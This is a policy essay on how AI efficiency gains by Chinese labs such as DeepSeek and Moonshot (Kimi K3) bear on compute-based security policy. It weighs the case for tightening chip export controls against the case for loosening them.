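# How governments should update security policy after a rival's surprise gains in AI efficiency

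## Compute, efficiency and the policies that depend on them

Governments base much of their artificial intelligence (AI) security policy on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute suits officials because they can estimate how many chips a company owns, restrict the sale of more, or set legal thresholds based on it. This approach works as long as compute is a fair guide to what a developer can build. Twice in the past two years, a Chinese company has released a model close to the best American ones at a price few Western analysts expected, and each time governments had to ask whether compute was still a fair guide.

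DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and said that it had used far less money and computing power than its American rivals. Within days, the White House press secretary said the National Security Council was looking into the implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). President Trump called the release a wake-up call and welcomed cheaper methods (Nolan, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, 2025). One of his advisers thought intellectual property theft was possible (Reuters, *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*).

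In July 2026 the surprise came from Kimi K3, a model built by Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, alleged that Moonshot had gained access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He also accused the company of large-scale copying from Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Nvidia's chief executive replied that the United States should embrace Chinese AI, while others in Silicon Valley were soon arguing over a ban on Chinese models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

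These reactions are based on different assumptions about the cause. Clever methods, smuggled chips and copied outputs can all make a model look cheap, and each would require a different response.

### Training, running and copying a model

To train a model, a developer uses chips to process a vast number of examples and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

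Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes additional compute for every answer. A developer may manage either training or inference and struggle with the other. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and does not fit on a single Nvidia DGX B200 server, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind said in the article that a small laboratory can reduce the compute needed to make such a model "even if it can't afford to serve one."

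Training gets cheaper because better chips give more FLOP per dollar and better methods give more capability per FLOP. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the gain from chips hardware price performance and the gain from methods algorithmic efficiency. Together these cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Anyone reading a headline about a cheap model needs to distinguish the two, because only better methods change what 10^25 FLOP can produce. When that changes, a rule based on FLOP covers a different set of models from the one its drafters intended.

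Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability with the methods and data available at the time. Analysts often express the pace of improvements in it as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, the author's best guess is that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, a halving time of under four months, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold a year. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because the author thinks better training data may account for most of the gain.

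Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a special case of better data. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. This saving depends on someone else having already trained the stronger model.

A last route is to use an open-weight model instead of training one. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whereas users reach a closed-weight model only through its developer. Kimi K3 is open-weight. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can undo such a release. Users can strip out the safeguards and copy the files, and the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. A newcomer then needs only enough compute to run it.

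### Where policy relies on compute

Threat assessment is the least visible of the three policies at issue. Officials cannot look inside every laboratory, so they judge who could build a dangerous model by who has the chips. Pilz and colleagues argue that abilities such as finding exploitable software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon probably require high performance, so the developers who spend most on compute will probably reach them first. They allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took around 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same period, and similar tools could matter for bioweapons. A compute threshold writes the inference from compute to danger into law by requiring oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

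Chip controls are export rules that restrict a rival's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, which since October 2022 have barred sales to China of chips above set performance limits. Officials expect that with fewer chips, a rival will have less training compute, build weaker models and run fewer copies of them. Efficiency gains complicate this, because a method that halves the compute a model needs helps a restricted developer as much as doubling its chips would. However, developers not subject to the controls can use the same method, and they have more chips.

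Government testing relies on compute less directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American model-testing body, and UK AISI examine new models for dangerous abilities, above all in hacking. CAISI had already tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The two bodies tested Kimi K3 together at short notice. Moonshot released the model on its own servers on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that K3 fell well short of the leading American models at hacking. Such bodies use compute to decide whose models to examine first. Compute also underlies their hope of a warning period, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to repair weaknesses before others obtain the same abilities without safeguards. If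 followers need less compute than officials think, the warning period will be shorter than expected.

### The access effect and the performance effect

More efficient training does not necessarily favour the side with fewer chips, as Pilz and colleagues show. In their model, performance depends on a developer's compute budget, and efficiency improves over time, so the same budget yields higher performance next year than this year. This has two effects. The access effect is that any given performance requires less compute, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every compute budget yields higher performance, including the largest.

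Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 5, and a new method cuts the compute needed for any level of capability to a tenth. Both developers learn the method, and neither buys more chips. The results can be easily compared using Epoch AI's notion of effective compute, which is the actual amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

| | Actual compute | Effective compute before | Effective compute after |
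|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Follower | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The leader's old model, which took 100 units of compute to train, now takes 10. The follower still cannot train it, because its 5 units do only the work that 50 did before. It remains twenty times behind the leader in effective compute.

Suppose also that one dangerous ability appears at 40 of the old units and a greater one at 400. Before the gain, only the leader could build a model with the lesser ability, and nobody could build one with the greater. Afterwards both developers can build a model with the lesser ability, but only the leader can build one with the greater. A government would have to watch both developers to see that one danger had spread and a new one had appeared.

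In the same example, with fixed budgets, the follower reaches the leader's old level once efficiency has risen twentyfold. That takes about 16 months if efficiency improves tenfold a year and about 33 months if it improves threefold. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag in months even though the ratio between the two stays the same. An official who hears that a rival's lag has shrunk cannot infer from this alone that the rival has gained relative strength.

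Pilz and colleagues present their curves as a concept and make no claim about the real slopes. Several of their assumptions fail in practice, and they fail in different directions:

- Developers do not share every gain. If only the follower finds the tenfold method, it has 50 effective units against the leader's 100, and the gap narrows to a factor of two until the leader adopts the method too. If the leader finds it and keeps it secret, the gap widens to 200.
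- Some tasks have a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further compute adds almost nothing. At a ceiling the performance effect disappears while the access effect continues, and followers catch up.
- Some methods pay off more at scale. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Gains of that sort favour the leader.
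- Budgets grow. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies put their efficiency savings into training smarter models, so that spending rises.

Open weights cut across all of this, because a follower that downloads a model needs no training budget at all.

### Forecasts and surprises

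For policy purposes, a surprise is the gap between a stated forecast and what observers later found. This definition excludes much of the alarm in January 2025, which concerned a general belief that the United States had a strong lead. Nobody can measure how wrong that belief was, because it included no estimate of the lead's size and no date.

The forecasts of summer 2026 were somewhat better. Shortly before Kimi K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* placed the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast arguably survived, although many commentators treated K3 as a refutation. Western analysts had also broadly agreed that Chinese models were at least six months behind. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils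 ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) describes how GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, undermined that consensus. UK AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, so the consensus was too confident, but not by much.

When a forecast fails, the reason for the error matters more than its size. Suppose analysts predicted that the follower in the example would have 50 effective units, and it actually has 100.

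The trend may be faster, with efficiency rising twentyfold for everyone instead of tenfold. In that case, the leader stands at 2,000, and every compute threshold is going out of date sooner than its drafters planned.

Efficiency may instead have risen tenfold, as predicted, and the follower may have doubled its result by distilling the leader's model. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of this kind of distillation, but Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, judged K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone." Limits on access to the leader's model might reduce distillation, whereas limits on chips would do little to prevent it.

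The rival may instead have been better placed than anyone thought, with 10 units of compute where analysts had counted 5. Chips rented abroad could explain the gap, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has pointed out how easily Chinese companies can rent them. Unusually good engineers, who are harder to count, could also put a rival ahead of analysts' estimates. In either case, the general trend could match the forecast, and analysts would have been wrong only about one company.

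All three accounts end at 100, so the released model cannot show which is right, and a single release may combine them. For DeepSeek, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* firmly attributes the surprise to the rival's position. It argues that the cost and performance continued a long-standing trend, and that people were surprised because a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over its earlier Kimi K2, a gain that also falls within the range Epoch AI's newsletter considers plausible for a single year.

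Governments and their advisers have drawn four different policy conclusions from these events. Some would keep or tighten chip controls, arguing that compute still limits what a rival can train and run, and that efficient models from China mostly expose gaps in enforcement. Others would loosen the controls, arguing that scarcity pushes a rival to invent methods that need less compute. A third group would rely less on compute limits of any kind and prepare defences, arguing that efficiency will eventually put any given capability within reach of many developers. A fourth would use compute limits now, while the few largest developers still reach dangerous capabilities first and governments can still oversee them.

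## The case for keeping or tightening chip controls

Supporters of chip controls mostly accept that DeepSeek's engineering was as good as it looked. They argue that better methods raise the value of every chip, so a rival's gain in efficiency is a reason to guard chips more closely. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares chips to oil reserves, which would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol. The comparison holds only if companies use their savings to build stronger models and the rival finds chips harder to obtain than ideas.

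### Routine gains, spent on stronger models

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, compares AI with Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years. For decades, people could predict the doubling without knowing which company would achieve it. Allen thinks the same is true of AI, and says American companies had already found some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them private.

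In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published days after R1 came out, Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. He put V3 a factor of two behind the American models it was being compared with, which had been built about a year earlier. By those estimates, V3 would have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much as they did.

The fourfold figure is only a guess. In 2020 his own team put gains from methods alone at 1.68-fold a year, and at that rate the expected saving would have been about 3.4-fold. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay gives a doubling every 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. That range is so wide that almost any cheap model can be said afterward to fit the trend. The case for controls can still hold if this first step is weak, because American companies could use DeepSeek's methods whether or not anyone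 had expected them.

How companies use their savings matters more. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 60% for $50 million. Amodei argues that leading companies would still spend the full $100 million, because a more capable model is worth so much, and on his numbers they would reach about 66%. A competitor with $10 million would go from 40% to 46% with the same method, so the gap would still be 20 points.

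Events after R1 fit this account. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced nearly 50% more spending on chips and data centres for 2025 than in 2024, itself a record year, although many commentators had expected demand for AI chips to collapse. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips from Amazon also jumped as customers tried to run DeepSeek's models. Companies plan data centres long before they announce them, so DeepSeek probably caused little of this spending, but it did not discourage it either. The argument depends on larger training runs continuing to bring worthwhile gains and on investors continuing to fund them.

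### Methods spread more easily than chips

DeepSeek described nearly all its innovations in detail in its papers. American university researchers reproduced some of the results, and American companies began adapting the techniques to their own, much larger, stocks of chips. DeepSeek cannot copy those stocks, because China has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Only ASML makes the machines, and its chief executive has estimated that the export ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Allen expects American secrets to leak as well, through espionage, distillation and conversation between researchers. He concludes that a country should rely on its data centres, the advantage it can physically control.

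One weakness of this argument is that it relies on Chinese laboratories publishing their methods, as DeepSeek chose to do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, and they could do the same with their methods. Anthropic answers that finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. It calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) similarly rejects the idea that scarcity breeds better methods, arguing that if it did, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

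Allen also replies that American companies were pursuing efficiency just as hard without a shortage, and that nobody knows how far ahead China might now be if it had been free to buy every chip it wanted.

The other weakness is that Chinese companies can still get access to restricted chips. In January 2025 Amodei thought smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but would struggle with a million. Since then, according to Anthropic's paper, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The paper also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which export law did not cover when the paper came out in May 2026.

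The US government has also allowed some sales itself. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule permitting sales of advanced AI chips to China. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, by Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) fellow Chris McGuire, called the rule strategically incoherent and unenforceable. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. By November, a House committee had said that the government approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline on a CFR page. Those chips may not all have been delivered, but the number is close to the million that Amodei thought could not be smuggled.

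Supporters can fairly answer that a government can refuse export licences for chips, even though it cannot recall a published paper. This is a stronger argument for the policy they want than for the one the United States has had.

### Who benefits from the argument

Several advocates of chip controls have money at stake. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Controls also leave more chips for American AI companies. Nvidia cannot make enough to meet demand, so, as Allen notes, any chip sold to China would otherwise have gone to a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is preparing to go public and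 is ahead of OpenAI. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it loses sales to the controls.

The think tanks are less exposed to conflicts of interest, and CSIS states that no direct sponsor paid for its report. But they are not independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the paper that defined the access and performance effects and RAND's commentary. He also commented on a draft of Allen's CSIS report, which quotes Amodei on reinvestment.

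### How long controls take to work

Both RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation argue that people judged the controls too early. The rules only came fully into force in October 2023, after a year in which a loophole let Nvidia sell China nearly equivalent chips, and a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship. The Foundation says the rules target a country's total training resources, so one laboratory's good model is little evidence of whether they work. The performance limit is fixed at roughly the level of Nvidia's H100, so the hardware gap should widen every year as Nvidia's chips improve and China's stockpiles wear out. RAND describes the effect as cumulative, with no single point at which progress stops.

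Some early evidence came from DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." When its app became popular in early 2025, the company suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it lacked the chips to serve so many people.

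Supporters can always say that the controls need more time, so it helps that the Foundation specified two to three years. Counted from October 2023, that period ends between October 2025 and October 2026. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, near the end of the range, and was still only months behind the American leaders.

In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), McGuire says he thinks K3 shows China "becoming more reliant on U.S. technology, not less." He cites the White House's allegations about banned chips and copying. He adds that running a model as large as K3 requires advanced data-centre chips, almost all of which American companies design. He would therefore stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and ban the use of American chips to run those models anywhere in the world.

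He also offers this as an answer to distillation. Copying replaces only part of the training process, so a laboratory still needs compute for the rest. If he is right, chip controls would reduce the benefit of distillation even though they cannot prevent it.

Much of this rests on the White House's account of how Moonshot trained K3, and reliance on US chips may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the controls may speed up China's efforts to build its own advanced chips. But Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing already expects Washington to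 cut it off at any time and will subsidise its chipmakers regardless. If so, strict controls now would add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency while still slowing its AI work.

McGuire expects the American advantage to be larger in the summer of 2027 than it was in the summer of 2026, which is at least a testable prediction.

### What a lead buys

McGuire wants a longer lead mainly because it would give the United States time to write safety rules. He argues that while China is close behind, American politicians will not pass rules that might let it catch up, and Chinese developers will cut corners because catching up looks possible. Anthropic makes a similar argument and thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

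A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much lead time controls could provide. If both sides share the same methods and the compute each side has stays fixed, halving the rival's compute delays it by the time efficiency gains take to halve the compute needed for a given model. That is 3.6 months if efficiency improves tenfold a year and 7.6 months if it improves threefold. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model, China would be about a year behind at the faster pace and 26 months behind at the slower.

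So Anthropic's range is plausible, provided that distillation does not close the gap. But the gains that make chips more valuable in the Ford comparison also speed up progress, which shortens the delay a given restriction causes.

This matters most for abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The leader's further progress doesn't stop a follower from reaching that level a year or two later. Pilz and colleagues accept this and hope leaders will use the time before then to prepare defences. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it gave selected partners early access to a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Pilz and colleagues doubt the same approach would work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with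 better models.

The Foundation for American Innovation concedes more. It expects 2024-level models to spread whatever governments do and thinks licensing rules for them are likely to fail. Its case for controls, like Amodei's, is mainly about power between states, where being ahead matters in itself. Amodei fears a world in which China matches the United States in AI and then puts more of its talent and industry into military uses. Ding doubts that a short lead would decide such a contest, because armed forces took decades to absorb electricity. Amodei's later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives a reason to think AI could be different. It says that progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI now helps build its successors.

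A longer lead would also have to be used to slow development for safety, and so far there is little sign that it would be. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for such a slowdown, citing China and saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as too divided to act. Amodei himself would slow down only as far as he could without letting China catch up. Nobody in this debate has said how large a lead would be enough to change the politics, and a lead over China would do nothing about the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

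Ding is also unconvinced that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that when teams keep their progress private, adding competitors increases risk at low levels of capability and reduces it at higher ones.

Amodei replies that extra time is more useful than it used to be. He writes that in 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much from a pause, but that researchers could now use a year or two to study how models go wrong and greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would require audits and limit how far AI may speed up its own development, while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators inside the company.

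Ding thinks tighter controls would damage cooperation with China on safety, and Beijing's response to the September essay gives him some support. Stan (2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) reports that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. The White House announced that same month that it was taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is poor evidence of how Beijing would react to the controls Amodei and McGuire want, because Washington was also approving large chip sales around that time.

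## The case for loosening chip controls

Critics of chip controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same releases. Some claim only that the controls failed, because Chinese developers built strong models anyway. Others claim that the controls did harm, leaving China stronger or American companies weaker than they would have been under free trade. A strong Chinese model is some evidence of failure, although controls can delay a rival without stopping it. It is not evidence of harm, because that depends on what Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted. A government might respond to a failing policy by closing the gaps in it, but it should drop a harmful policy even if it could enforce it perfectly.

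In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that the controls have failed. They report that Tencent used restricted chips and also powered a large model, Hunyuan-Large, with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. They conclude that efficiency gains across machine learning have eroded the American advantage. Most of those gains would presumably have come without the controls, so the gains make the controls less useful without making them harmful.

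### Scarcity and efficiency

John Villasenor made the best-known argument that chip controls do harm in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the week DeepSeek alarmed the stock market. He argues that a company with nearly unlimited compute feels little pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add more of the best chips, so they looked for ways to train with less compute. He expects China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, which would give it plentiful compute as well as the methods it learned when compute was scarce.

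This argument holds only if Chinese laboratories are more efficient than they would have been with more chips. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* suggests that, with more chips, Chinese companies might just have copied the American path of massive investment.

Some of DeepSeek's work fits the argument well. It trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia developed for China to comply with the 2022 rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100 did, and The Cipher Brief partly credits DeepSeek's results to its work on that problem. With H100s, the engineers would have had much less reason to do this work. But it mostly recovered speed that unrestricted customers already had with the H100.

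The origin of DeepSeek's other methods is less clear. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text to 5–13% of the usual amount. In the July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng said the idea came from a young researcher's study of how such designs had evolved, and a team then spent months making it work. But he also said DeepSeek studied new designs to get more out of limited resources. He called the result "quite ordinary" by American standards and thought it surprised Silicon Valley only because a Chinese company had joined in.

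In the same interview he estimated that China's best laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to weaker model designs and training, and half to getting less out of their data. So the laboratories with far more chips were also more efficient. Google had as much compute as anyone when its researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It also did much of the early work on models that activate only some of their parameters for each word, a design that DeepSeek later refined.

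In 2023 DeepSeek was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so RAND's objection that start-ups with few chips should lead the field if scarcity produces better methods applies inside China too. However, the giants had more money than DeepSeek and rarely tried new designs, so it may help to have enough chips to experiment but too few to be careless with them.

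Liang gave the scarcity argument its best support two years later, at a meeting with investors in May 2026. According to a transcript in The Low Down, a publication of the firm Momentum Works, he said that Chinese companies had an advantage on cost and that American companies don't develop the skill "because they don't have to do it." DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified it. But *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek said it was genuine. Even if it is, Liang was raising money at the time and had a reason to praise his company's thrift.

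In the leaked minutes, DeepSeek also says it believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders with about a twentieth of their compute, Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang's figure supports the scarcity argument only if training efficiency is improving fairly slowly for everyone, because much of the saving may come simply from being late. The follower in the earlier example also had a twentieth of the leader's compute. Using ordinary methods, it trailed by about 16 months when efficiency rose tenfold a year, which is within DeepSeek's range. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, DeepSeek would be using its compute four to seven times as well as the trend predicts.

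Even then, Liang himself does not think scarcity has helped on balance. According to the minutes, he attributed every American advantage, including talent, to compute. He also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on chips. His view is a reason to doubt the claim of harm, at least for DeepSeek, the company that inspired it.

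Another problem with the scarcity argument is that the chips may not have been very scarce. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites a Chinese report that big technology companies there increasingly buy Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly, without middlemen. Villasenor rightly mentions the black market as another weakness of the controls, but the more chips got through, the weaker the case that the controls made Chinese engineers more efficient.

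### A protected market for Huawei

Huang, the Nvidia chief executive, makes a different argument, that Washington has forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, he told the Associated Press in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By the first half of 2026 its share was 34%. It shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers IDC follows also grew, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

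The sales give Chinese chipmakers money for their next designs. They also give programmers a reason to stop writing for CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers rely on. Zhang reports that DeepSeek is using its own programming language to adapt its models to Huawei's chips, losing only 1–2% in performance. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry, since DeepSeek can also get "some noncompliant chips."

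Research on earlier controls gives this argument some support. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. They compared goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly left out. Affected Chinese firms imported much less of the restricted goods, raised research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patents. This is the critics' best evidence of harm because the goods left out help estimate what would have happened without controls.

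However, *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending among Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names firms that American exporters may supply only with a licence. The study matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones, using data from 2015 to 2022. We can learn little from either study about the AI chip rules, which began in October 2022. A rise in patents also doesn't show that a firm has matched the product it lost, and advanced chips are harder to replace than most products because the machines that make them are also controlled.

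Washington's influence on this market is also hard to separate from Beijing's. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and does not sell chips, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is building the rival it fears. But he also notes that China set up a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has discouraged its companies from buying from Nvidia. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, Beijing was already steering buyers towards local chips. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely "isn't realistic."

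Huang's commercial interest is obvious, and his credibility has suffered this autumn. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators questioned him in December about smuggling and about his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of diverting chips to China. He testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, said the scandal had undone years of advocacy, whether or not he was right.

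His position has also become more moderate than his critics suggest. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that the world should build its AI on American technology, but also that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. That second principle is close to what supporters of controls want, so the dispute is over how much of the older technology to sell.

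### Lost customers and foreign users

A third argument is that the controls cost American companies sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts Nvidia's lost sales at $8 billion in one quarter. Taken alone, this is not very persuasive, because Nvidia easily finds other buyers.

The loss of users to Chinese models could matter more. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were Chinese. The Diplomat argues that the country that spreads AI most widely may gain more from it than the country with the best model. It adds that efficient models create a market for weaker Chinese chips, which are good enough to run them. Beijing took up the theme of spreading AI widely at its main AI conference in July 2026, where it promoted "open source" and "inclusive AI" (Zheng,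 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*).

The argument is weakest where it links DeepSeek's openness to chip controls. Liang said in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing its work and earned respect for it, and he told investors in 2026 that openness had been the plan from the start. A chip shortage may be another reason for openness, since a lab without enough chips to serve foreign customers loses little by letting others host its model. But even if Nvidia could sell freely to China tomorrow, developers in Jakarta or Nairobi would still have a cheap model to download.

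The argument is stronger against some newer proposals, such as McGuire's proposed worldwide ban on running Chinese models on American chips. The ban would give a foreign company that already relied on Kimi K3 a reason to look for chips from Huawei, which is what Huang says he wants to avoid.

### Rules at home

The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. He added that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Such a law would bind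 Anthropic and OpenAI but not Moonshot, so passing it in alarm at a Chinese release would slow only American companies.

K3 is poor evidence for Sacks's argument, because the approval rules were still proposals in July and cannot have helped Moonshot catch up. His argument is a forecast that depends on how long testing would delay a release compared with the length of the American lead. A two-week test would use up little of a six-month lead. Local bans on data centres are a more serious problem for his side, but only because compute still matters, which is also the premise of chip controls.

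Sacks's argument is also convenient for the industry. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg columnist who called Chinese advances a potential "gift" to American companies that oppose regulation. And if AI leads erode as quickly as critics of chip controls say, giving up safety rules to protect a lead gains very little time.

### What the critics would do instead

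Villasenor wants the United States to compete through investment and light regulation and to stop trying to hold its rivals back. Mueller compares chip controls with American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which the government abandoned after protests from business and civil society. He credits that decision with making the internet safer and the United States a leader in the market for digital certificates. But encryption is software, which anyone can copy, and supporters of chip controls are counting on chips being harder to copy.

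One compromise is to allow sales of older chips, as the January 2026 rule does for the H200. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest design, according to Egypt Independent, and the US government takes 25% of the revenue. Supporters hope that Chinese developers will keep using Nvidia's software and buy less from Huawei, while American companies keep the best chips.
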